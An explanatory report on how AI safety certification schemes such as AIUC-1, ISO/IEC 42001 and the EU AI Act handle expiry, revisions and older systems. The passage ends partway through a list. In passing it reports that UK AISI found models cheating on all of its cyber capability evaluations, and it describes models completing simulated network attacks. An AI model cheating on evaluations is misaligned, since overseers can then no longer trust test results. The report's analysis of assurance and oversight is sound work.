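# Keeping AI safety certification valid when the requirements change every few months

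## What an AI safety certificate says and why its requirements keep changing

An AI safety certificate is a statement by an independent body that a named AI system, or the organisation that runs it, met a named set of requirements when the body assessed it. Vendors pay for the assessment, and customers rely on the certificate instead of testing every product themselves. Hospitals, factories and data centres have long held similar certificates. AI certificates are only a few years old, and some schemes revise their requirements every quarter while their certificates last a year or more. A vendor can therefore hold a valid certificate to requirements that the scheme has since replaced several times. The weight such a certificate should carry depends on how long certificates last, whether older systems may stay on older requirements, and which events should reopen an assessment.

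### Who issues certificates and who relies on them

Most certification vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write industrial standards. ISO/IEC (2020), the standard that sets the field's terms, defines a scheme as a set of rules that describes the things being assessed, identifies the requirements they must meet and provides the method for checking them. A requirement is any stated need or expectation, and schemes often break it down into controls, the specific measures that satisfy it. A vendor can check its own product, and a customer can check a supplier's, but certification requires an assessor who is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the product, according to a draft guide for people who run schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025). The scheme's owner develops and maintains it, and may be a government, a trade association or the certifying body itself.

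AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 and does much of the certification work itself. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by an auditor at Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes the process. The vendor and the assessors first agree on which agents to assess. AIUC then identifies unmet requirements and helps the vendor meet them. It next runs adversarial tests on the agent for false statements, data leaks, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm, sends its report to AIUC,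 which issues the certificate.

AIUC also accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certified vendors can buy. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compared this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. This partly answers the criticism, but only for agents that AIUC has insured. The arrangement also matters when requirements change, because AIUC decides whether a new requirement applies to existing certificate holders and earns its money from them.

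Independent certification bodies issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards) sets the rules for those bodies, including rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The market is growing quickly. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The same month BSI, a British certification body, launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

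The people who rely on the results are mostly corporate buyers. Sigman mentions procurement teams that now ask vendors about AI governance, and regulated firms that expect such questions from auditors and regulators. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets vendors in its public registry display an AIUC-1 mark so that other companies can judge their agents. Issuers encourage buyers to interpret certificates broadly. BSI markets its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as a way for vendors to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Under the much narrower interpretation in the ISO/IEC draft guide, a statement of conformity conveys assurance that the object has met the specified requirements, and on its own it gives no contractual or legal guarantee.

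Strictly, a certificate applies to one system, one set of requirements and one date. The system may be narrower than a buyer supposes. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. According to Sigman, a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, which leaves the others without a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management, not how any particular agent behaves. AIUC retests agents every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

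### Three ways a certificate goes out of date

An AI system can change after it is certified. A vendor may replace the model underneath an agent, give the agent a new tool or tune it on customers' feedback. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds that even when the vendor does nothing, the data a system meets in use can drift away from the data used to test it. In either case the requirements may still be sound, but the assessor checked a different system or tested it on different data.

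The requirements can also change while the system stays the same. The agent is no worse after a revision, and its certificate is still true, but the certificate covers only the old requirements.

New evidence can also show that a requirement was too weak from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided two examples in 2026. In July it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use during a test changes the ability that the test measures. A scheme whose requirement relies on a capped test, or on one that a model can cheat, may have been passing systems it should have failed, even if neither the system nor the wording of the requirement has changed.

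The main reason to distinguish these causes is that they call for different remedies. If the system changes, someone should retest it. If the scheme is revised, an assessor may only need to check certificate holders against whatever is new. A weak requirement is harder to deal with because the scheme's owner has to repair it first; reassessing every holder against it would produce the same passes again. The vendor knows when it changed its agent, and the owner knows when it revised the scheme, but outside researchers whom neither is watching may be the first to find a weakness in a requirement.

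Schemes manage all this with a few devices:

- The *validity period* is the longest time for which anyone may rely on a certificate without a full reassessment. It is twelve months for AIUC-1, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by a vendor of customer service agents, and three years for ISO/IEC 42001.
- A *surveillance audit* is a smaller check of a certificate holder between full assessments. startiso's *Module 5*, a training guide to ISO/IEC 42001, stresses that it does not re-audit the whole management system.
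- A *transition period* is the time that holders have to meet a new version of the requirements before certificates to the old version lapse.
- *Grandfathering* means letting products approved under older requirements stay on them after newer ones take effect.
- A *change trigger* is an event, defined in advance, that obliges someone to review a certificate, a requirement or a recommendation. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* has an example from healthcare: organisations that this body certifies must report changes that affect their certification during its three years, and AACI then reviews what each change means for the certificate.

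### Why AI requirements move so fast

A standard needs a stable method that independent people can apply with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI undermines this in several ways. The same model can give different outputs to the same input. Models can often score well on benchmarks by relying on surface patterns, and a small shift in the data can sharply reduce their performance. Harmful behaviour in language models may appear only in long interactions with prompts and tools, where a single score will miss it. Since vendors update their models often, they conclude that one evaluation at launch is not enough. They acknowledge that repeating the full evaluation each time can cost too much, and they want standards to specify in advance what a vendor can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes require a formal reassessment. They argue for such a rule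 but report no trial of it.

Security requirements have an additional problem because attackers improve too. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. AISI warned at the time that test networks without defences would soon no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it began building harder ones.

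The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The result has limits because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no defenders were at work on the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Reliable success on the hard network came less than eight months after the first success on the easy one.

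AISI has also tried to estimate the rate of this progress by tracking the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a twelve-month certificate, task length would nearly triple at the slower rate and grow almost sixfold at the faster one. The estimate comes from a narrow set of tasks, and newer models have already outpaced it.

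AISI does not issue certificates, and no vendor loses one because of its results. The results matter to certification because schemes such as AIUC-1 require adversarial testing, and withstanding the attacks available in February is little evidence that an agent can withstand those available in December. In July, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards, Constantin (2026) described models becoming too capable for the benchmarks that measure hacking skill, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*. A scheme that left its security requirements unchanged for three years would be asking vendors to defend against outdated attacks, so frequent revision is reasonable, but it creates problems for certificates already issued.

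### Living guidelines and where the comparison fails

Medicine has dealt with advice going out of date for longer than AI safety certification has. Guideline developers traditionally rewrote a whole guideline every few years. In a *living guideline*, they update individual recommendations, the counterparts of requirements in a certification scheme, as new evidence appears. In *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe regular searches for new studies and pre-agreed triggers for revising a recommendation. These searches are called evidence surveillance, which is unrelated to surveillance audits. Teams working on COVID-19 searched daily at the height of the pandemic, and those working on stroke search every three months.

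Cheyne and colleagues also noticed that members of guideline panels were readier to make a recommendation on uncertain evidence when they knew they could revisit it within weeks or months. If scheme owners behave the same way, one benefit of quarterly revision is that they can publish a requirement before the evidence is complete and correct it three months later. This observation comes from people who produce living guidelines themselves, mostly in Australia, and they did not measure the effect.

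Certificates differ from medical guidelines most in how people rely on them. A guideline is advice, so when a recommendation changes, doctors can adopt it for their next patients without revoking anything from earlier ones. But buyers write certificates into contracts, and conformity with a standard can have legal consequences. In the EU, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, a provider that follows an officially cited standard can claim a presumption that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A revision can therefore change the position of parties who have already signed contracts, some of whom will have set their prices by the older version.

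Cheyne and colleagues ran into this limit in medicine when they asked whether living methods would also suit health technology assessment, which informs decisions about which treatments a health system pays for. They cautiously concluded that the methods would suit some technologies. But they found these decisions harder to change than guideline recommendations, because local rules on regulation and reimbursement govern them, and because payers can revise them only as often as they can vary their price and supply contracts. They also warned against updating faster than the health system can respond. Here, certification looks much more like reimbursement than clinical advice.

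Medicine also has an easier task because a drug stays the same compound when a recommendation about it is updated, whereas a vendor may replace an AI agent's model twice in the same period. Experience with living guidelines is therefore relevant to revised requirements and weak ones, but has little relevance to systems that change.

### An agent certified in February 2026

Suppose an AI customer service agent passes its assessment in February 2026 and receives a certificate valid for twelve months. The scheme revises its requirements in April, July and October. In November, the vendor sends the certificate, which is valid for three more months, to a bank that is deciding whether to buy the agent. What can the bank conclude from it?

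The bank can conclude that in February an independent assessor found that this agent met the requirements then in force. It is less certain that the agent still meets those requirements, because the vendor may have changed it since, and the bank would need to see later test results. According to Fin, AIUC-1 requires the vendor to have the agent tested at least every three months to keep the certificate valid, so the bank should be able to ask for at least two newer sets of results.

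The bank probably cares most about the October requirements, but the February assessment does not show whether the agent meets them. The three revisions may not have changed anything relevant to a customer service agent, or the July revision may have fixed a test that the agent passed only because the test was weak. The bank would receive the same certificate in either case, so what it can safely assume depends on what the scheme required the vendor to do after each revision.

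## What private AI certification schemes do when their requirements change

Much like the scheme in the bank's example, AIUC-1 revises its requirements quarterly and issues twelve-month certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 changes far more slowly, and certificate holders still cited its 2023 edition in August 2026. The two schemes also differ in how clearly they specify whether already certified vendors must meet revised requirements.

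### AIUC-1's releases in 2026

In July 2026, AIUC explained how it runs the scheme in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. AIUC attached the text of its 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in force, each a sentence or two of general wording. Requirement B006, for instance, obliges a vendor to stop its agents from acting beyond their intended scope and privileges. Under B006, AIUC lists controls that the vendor should put in place and others that are optional. Its examples of these controls are much more specific, such as watching for unauthorised changes to tool definitions that reach the agent through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools.

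AIUC also treats some evidence as mandatory and some as supplemental, makes several requirements optional, and uses a scoping method to decide which requirements apply to a given agent. A revision can therefore change a lot of text without creating new work for a particular certificate holder.

Secondary accounts give the following counts of what AIUC changed:

| Release | Requirements changed | Controls changed | Other details |
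|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 26 | no count | AIUC merged two requirements into others |
| 15 April 2026 | 14 | 23 | Accounts differ on whether the 23 controls were new |
| 15 July 2026 | 8 | 41 | 51 requirements in force afterwards |

The accounts that count changes stop at the July release, although the quarterly schedule calls for another in October. For the April release, CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* uses the phrase "updated or added", while other accounts use only one of the two words. The difference matters to a certificate holder because an added control may require a safeguard that the vendor lacks, while an updated one may only reword the requirement for a safeguard it already has. AIUC keeps a versioned history of changes on its website and on GitHub, where a buyer can look up individual controls.

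AIUC changed fewer requirements with each release, but it changed more controls in July than in April. Perhaps the general requirements are settling while the detailed controls keep changing. Three releases are limited evidence, though, and some of January's changes were probably cleanup, since AIUC had launched the standard only in 2025. The January mergers look like cleanup. In one, AIUC merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into another on who is accountable for them. It kept the retired requirement's number in the text with a note of where the content went, so someone holding an older audit report can still trace it.

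According to CraftedTrust, the April release moved the standard closer to the protocols that agents use, with more attention to approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and the monitoring of third parties. A standard revised every five years would miss these details. Quarterly revision still misses some updates. In the July text, AIUC suggests that vendors draw on a 2023 edition of the classification of attacks on AI published by NIST, the US standards agency, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition in the submission itself.

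### What reaches a holder between audits

AIUC says it keeps up with change through recurring technical evaluations and an annual reassessment. It mentions no transition period and no check of existing certificate holders against a new release. This fits Lenny Zeltser's observation that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If he is right, and AIUC adds a mandatory requirement in July, a vendor whose certificate runs until the following February does not have to meet it until then. A requirement that AIUC releases the week after an audit would go unchecked for almost a year.

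That is the most likely interpretation, but AIUC does not confirm it in the submission. It cites its re-certification procedures without describing them, and they could include a rule that shortens the delay. AIUC also gives banks a list of changes that should prompt them to reassess an agent, including a new model, tool or threat. The list does not include a new version of the assessment criteria, though AIUC says the list is not exhaustive.

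Some buyers may expect certificates to be more current than AIUC-1 requires. The wiki page *AIUC-1 — AI Agent Certification Standard* is part of a project that ranks organisations by the maturity of their agent security. To reach level five, an organisation must show certification "against the most recent quarterly refresh". A vendor would need a new audit every quarter to stay at that level, but AIUC reassesses only once a year. The ranking is an outside proposal with no force within the scheme, but a bank that adopted something like it would reject most valid AIUC-1 certificates within months of their issue.

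The technical tests are probably the fastest way for a revision to reach existing certificate holders. Five requirements oblige the vendor to have outside experts test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, outputs outside its intended scope, customer-defined risks, false statements and misuse of tools. A control on adversarial testing sets the same interval. Since AIUC runs the tests, it can add a new kind of attack in July, and every certified agent should then face that attack by October, whichever release of the standard its auditor used. AIUC does not state in the submission what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a retest. Under the adversarial testing controls, the vendor should assign each finding an owner and a deadline based on severity.

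Behavioural tests cannot cover every revision, however. Requirement A008 obliges vendors to prevent leaks of passwords and other credentials, and one of its controls concerns how vendors store them, for example encrypted or in a dedicated system. A tester who talks to an agent from outside can find out that it reveals a password when tricked, but would not learn that the vendor stores passwords unencrypted. An auditor has to check the storage, and audits take place once a year.

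Several controls also require vendors to keep up with new developments on their own. Vendors should review their rules for detecting attacks every quarter and update their list of risks as new threats or incidents appear. A conscientious vendor would therefore do some updating even if AIUC never changed its requirements, but the auditor will not see whether it did until the next annual audit.

### Which release a certificate refers to

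A buyer may see valid certificates that were announced months apart. Recraft (2025), an image generation company, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 22 December 2025. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported certificates for Fieldguide, which makes audit software, in May 2026, and for BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, on 18 November. The certificates last twelve months, so all three were probably valid when BlackLine announced its certificate.

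Recraft's certificate came before all three releases in the table. Fieldguide's came three weeks after the April release. An assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks, so Fieldguide's assessors may well have started work under the January text. BlackLine's assessment was probably under way when the October release was due. For Fieldguide and BlackLine, the requirements that applied depend on whether AIUC uses the release in force when the assessment begins or the one in force when it issues the certificate.

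The rules for assessors changed too. Schellman (2026) reports that it became AIUC's first accredited outside auditor on 3 February 2026, so Recraft's evidence was examined before any firm had that accreditation. Sensiba later received provisional accreditation, which becomes full after a witness audit, one that the accrediting body observes. A buyer who knows only that two vendors hold "AIUC-1" may be comparing assessments that differ in both requirements and assessors.

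Naming the version on each certificate would remove some of the confusion. AIUC recommends that a bank's record of an assessed system identify "the version of the assessment criteria", but it does not state whether AIUC-1 certificates do. Holders' public claims suggest that buyers cannot count on seeing the version. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' published policies, recorded in August that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had listed its certificates as ISO/IEC 27001:2022, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and AIUC-1, with no version given for AIUC-1. Cursor offers the certificates on request, and the version may appear on them.

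When the Cloud Security Alliance compared its own list of AI controls with other frameworks, it used the label "AIUC-1 (Q2 2026)", so anyone reading the comparison after 15 July can tell that it is a release behind. AIUC could easily give certificate readers the same help by printing the release and the audit date on the certificate's first page.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 needs fewer revisions

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines the management system an organisation uses to govern its AI, which consists of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. The certifier returns for surveillance audits nine to twelve months and 21 to 24 months after the initial audit, according to startiso's *Maintaining Compliance*.

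ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, sets out both standards clause by clause. For each clause, the certifier has to show which of its procedures meets the requirement, and NABCB's assessors comment on the answer. The rules also cover special audits outside the normal schedule and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates, according to iTeh Standards.

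ISO/IEC 17021-1 answers the two questions that AIUC leaves open in its submission. The certificate must identify the edition of the standard that the certifier used. If the certification requirements change, the certifier must notify its clients and then verify that each one meets the new requirements. Existing certificate holders must therefore meet a new edition, and the remaining question is how long the transition period should be.

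Such a rule is practical for ISO partly because ISO seldom has to apply it. If attackers invent a new form of prompt injection, an organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should identify it in its next risk assessment and decide how to respond. The standard itself doesn't need to change, because its requirement to assess risks and act on the results still works when the risks change. AIUC is more likely to need a new control or test for the attack.

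The drawback of this durability is that two companies can both run a proper risk process and reach very different results. One may block the new attack while the other accepts the remaining risk, and both keep their certificates. This supports Zeltser's advice that buyers check whether a vendor holds both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison gives some idea of the difference in breadth. For each of the 247 controls in its AI Controls Matrix, it judged whether another framework covered the same ground:

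| Framework | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 (Q2 2026) | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |

The general standard covers far more of the topics on this list. The figures probably overstate its coverage, since broad wording is easier to match with many specific controls. They also do not measure how hard a requirement is to meet or whether anyone tests the result. The Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so hostility to the newer scheme is unlikely to explain the gap.

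AIUC-1 has an optional requirement for a quality management system that could easily be part of an ISO standard, where it might stay unchanged for years, while its controls on MCP connections may need attention every quarter. AIUC publishes all its requirements on the same quarterly schedule, but it could apply different rules to existing certificate holders for these two kinds of requirement.

### Who decides that a revision binds

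In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser criticises vendors' freedom over scope and choice of auditor, as well as AIUC's many roles. Zeltser was writing about the certificate's value in general, but all three also affect what happens after a revision.

The vendor chooses which agent to submit, and with which tools and data flows. This scope partly determines which later revisions will affect the vendor. For example, requirement B010 covers security flaws in code that an agent writes, so a company that certifies its customer service agent but not its coding agent will have little to do if AIUC tightens B010. AIUC limits this freedom by selecting requirements according to the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting, but it can do so only for the agent the vendor submits.

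The vendor also picks and pays the auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, an older kind of assurance that accountants provide. An auditor that could decide whether a client must meet a new requirement before its annual audit would have a commercial reason to let the client wait, since being stricter could lose it the next contract. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have the same incentive, because their clients also choose and pay them. But they have less discretion, because the rules require them to verify clients against changed requirements and an accreditation body checks whether they do. AIUC accredits its own auditors and could impose the same duty.

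AIUC has the most power over the question. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that its many roles, from writing the standard to selling the insurance, create conflicts of interest at every step. The standard requires vendors to appoint independent third parties for the quarterly tests, and in practice AIUC runs the tests. It is independent of the vendor, but it also wrote the requirement and has a financial interest in the certificate.

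It is hard to predict how these interests would affect a decision on revisions. AIUC has a reason to wait for the annual audit, because certificate holders would dislike having to meet every new requirement immediately, and some would leave. But extra audits would create work for the auditors AIUC accredits and could make the certificate more valuable to buyers.

The founders reply that AIUC, as the insurer, would bear the losses. This is partly persuasive for revisions, because an insurer that learns of a new way for agents to leak customer data has a good reason to make its policyholders deal with it quickly. But AIUC could also protect itself by raising the premium or changing the policy at renewal. The certificate would stay the same, and a bank relying on it would not learn that the insurer now considered the risk greater.

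The argument is even weaker for harms that fall mainly on people outside the contract. AIUC-1's two requirements on society cover cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and the vendor must "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser notes that documentation alone can satisfy some of the society and safety requirements. An insurer's losses would be a poor guide to when stricter versions should take effect, because a policy for a business customer would cover little of the damage.

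Certificate holders and buyers both have some influence on the standard. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, holds a certificate and is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, according to the wiki page. KPMG, also a holder, describes a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large US companies, many of which presumably buy agents. This is not unusual, since industry also helps write ISO standards. But ISO leaves certification to others, while AIUC can both change a requirement and decide which of its customers must meet it.

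In the submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can give many institutions the same false confidence. It argues that any assurance framework should be open about its conflicts of interest, limitations and "refresh conditions". By that standard, AIUC should state prominently how soon a new mandatory requirement applies to existing certificate holders.

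### The joint offering with the AICPA

According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification that the AICPA and AIUC announced on 19 October 2026 combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's framework for reports on a service provider's controls. Bramwell reports that the partners present it as the first comprehensive and independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents.

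A change in requirements affects SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates differently. The common "Type II" SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on how well controls worked over a stated past period. The opinion does not cover the months that follow, so a later change in the criteria does not contradict it. An AIUC-1 certificate has a future expiry date, and buyers will naturally treat it as current until then.

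The halves also change at different speeds. Later the same month the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, with public comments due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). If AIUC keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish a new release at about the time those comments close. Unless AIUC consults vendors in a comparable way, they get less warning of an AIUC-1 revision than of a SOC 2 one, which makes it harder to justify requiring immediate compliance.

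The partnership could answer part of Zeltser's criticism, since AIUC-1 has so far relied on AIUC's own authority, and the AICPA is an established body that does not sell insurance on certified agents. It would not solve the problem of vendors choosing their auditors, because Zeltser first saw that problem in the market for SOC 2 reports. Its effect on existing certificate holders will depend on whether the AICPA gets a say in AIUC-1's releases and in when each one takes effect.

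## What the EU AI Act says about expiry, modification and older systems

AIUC can decide for itself when a new requirement applies to its certificate holders. In the EU, the 2024 AI Act settles much of this in advance. It limits how long certificates last, defines which changes require a new assessment and exempts many older systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, mainly to postpone and simplify the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the full current text.

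The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. No company has yet had to obtain a certificate under the high-risk rules, so any account of how those rules treat expiry and change has to be based on the Act's text.

### Which systems have a certificate to keep valid

The Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, which Annex III lists in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. The customer service agent in the bank's example would probably be in neither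 group.

The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name the *provider*. A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Whether a provider needs one depends partly on *harmonised standards*, which are European standards that the European Commission has formally cited in support of a law.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity period | Rules apply from |
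|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III) | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | Four years, if a notified body assesses it | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as hiring | The provider | No certificate | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Five years | 2 August 2028 |
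| Machinery, which legislators moved to Section B of Annex I in 2026 | Whoever machinery law requires | Outside the Act's certificate rules | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems in Annex III have no certificate to keep valid. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own system and signs a declaration that it meets the requirements. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years, update it "as appropriate" and monitor the tool in use, but Article 47 sets no expiry date for the declaration. Unless the provider makes a large enough change, the tool can stay on sale indefinitely based on its first self-assessment.

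The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, by contrast, a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Manufacturers can self-assess where product law allows it, provided they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

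Providers may choose any notified body, so the commercial pressure that Zeltser describes in the market for AIUC-1 audits could arise here too. There are two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. If the same company developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment and delegates the work to a notified body at the company's expense. The Commission can withdraw that delegation immediately if the body does the work badly.

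### How long certificates last

Article 44 sets the maximum validity periods in the table, five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. AIUC-1, which is updated quarterly, would have sixteen releases in four years. Each certificate is valid for the period stated on it, so a notified body that expects its tests to become outdated quickly could issue a certificate for one year, although the article doesn't require this.

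A provider can ask for an extension, again of up to four or five years, and the notified body must reassess the system before granting it. Notified bodies can also add supplements to a certificate, but a supplement is valid only as long as the certificate is, so a provider can't use supplements to postpone the full reassessment. Legislators postponed reassessments for medical devices and could do the same for AI systems.

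The European Commission's *Article 44* also requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate, in proportion to the problem, if it finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements. The provider can avoid this by correcting the fault within a deadline set by the notified body. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. Under Article 45, the notified body must also report a suspension or withdrawal to the national authority that supervises it and to other notified bodies, which should make it harder for a provider to take a failed system to a more lenient assessor.

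Article 44 requires a notified body to act when it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements. The article does not mention revised standards or require the body to check existing certificates when a standard is revised. ISO/IEC 17021-1, by contrast, requires certifiers to verify that every client meets changed requirements.

### Older systems can stay outside the rules

Legislators originally set the high-risk rules to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I systems from August 2027. The amendments delayed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

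Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect for it only if its provider later makes "significant changes" to its design. This exemption, known as grandfathering, has no end date for systems sold to private customers. A provider that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell it unchanged in 2032 without ever assessing it under the Act, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the first day.

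Under the preamble, the exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can sell more units of the same type and model without additional certification. This suits physical products, where a factory keeps making the same machine, but it is harder to apply to an online service that its provider updates every week. The preamble is also inconsistent about how much a system can change. One sentence protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", while another ends the protection only after a significant change. This leaves the status of small updates unclear, although the article itself uses the second, more generous wording.

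Providers of older systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities using them, must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as AI-generated if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The Act's outright prohibitions also apply to older systems.

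The legislators evidently thought that a four-month deadline was practical for a labelling rule, and that public bodies should not use unassessed high-risk systems forever. They did not give private buyers of these systems the same protection. A bank using an exempt hiring tool in 2031 might reasonably assume that it had been through the assessment required for newer tools.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

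The Act sets general requirements, such as that a high-risk system be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but it does not list tests. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write the detailed standards at the Commission's request. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts, and independent consultants check an annex that maps each part of a standard to the law.

A published standard has no special legal force until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Article 40 then gives systems that conform to the standard a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this shifts the burden of evidence, because the provider no longer has to defend its own methods in detail. They warn that if the standard's mapping to the law is vague,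 the presumption becomes weak and the risk of litigation rises.

Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves conformity in another way may lose the right to assess itself. A biometrics provider needs a notified body if it has applied only part of a harmonised standard, or if no harmonised standard or substitute exists.

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as part of a broader suite. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced this five days later.

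EN 18286 will probably go out of date as slowly as ISO/IEC 42001, since it too concerns how a company manages its work. But it covers only the quality management duty in Article 17, not the technical requirements for the system itself, such as robustness and data quality, which are in another part of the Act. A biometrics provider with only EN 18286 to rely on would still need a notified body. Standards that contain tests are the most likely to need frequent revision, and whether many providers can assess themselves depends on those same standards.

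Unlike AIUC-1, which has frequent releases, the EU's standards have so far been late. If the delay continues, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements.

When CEN or CENELEC revises a harmonised standard, the Commission cites the new edition in the Official Journal and withdraws the reference to the old one. It often sets a later date for the withdrawal, so that providers can use either edition during the transition. The withdrawal ends the presumption of conformity under the old edition but does not end the certificate. A provider that stays on the old edition after that is not automatically breaking the law, since the Act's requirements have not changed, but it has to show by other means that its system meets them.

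Bisconti and Galisai propose dividing the standards into two layers, which could make revisions less disruptive. General standards would define families of tests, and separate profiles for medicine, transport or banking would set the pass marks. If a pass mark for medical AI turned out to be too low, the standards bodies could revise only the medical profile, and providers in other sectors would not have to change anything.

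### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 43(4) is the Act's main change trigger. If a high-risk system that has already been through an assessment undergoes a *substantial modification*, it needs a new one, even if only its current user will go on using it. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if both of these conditions hold:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
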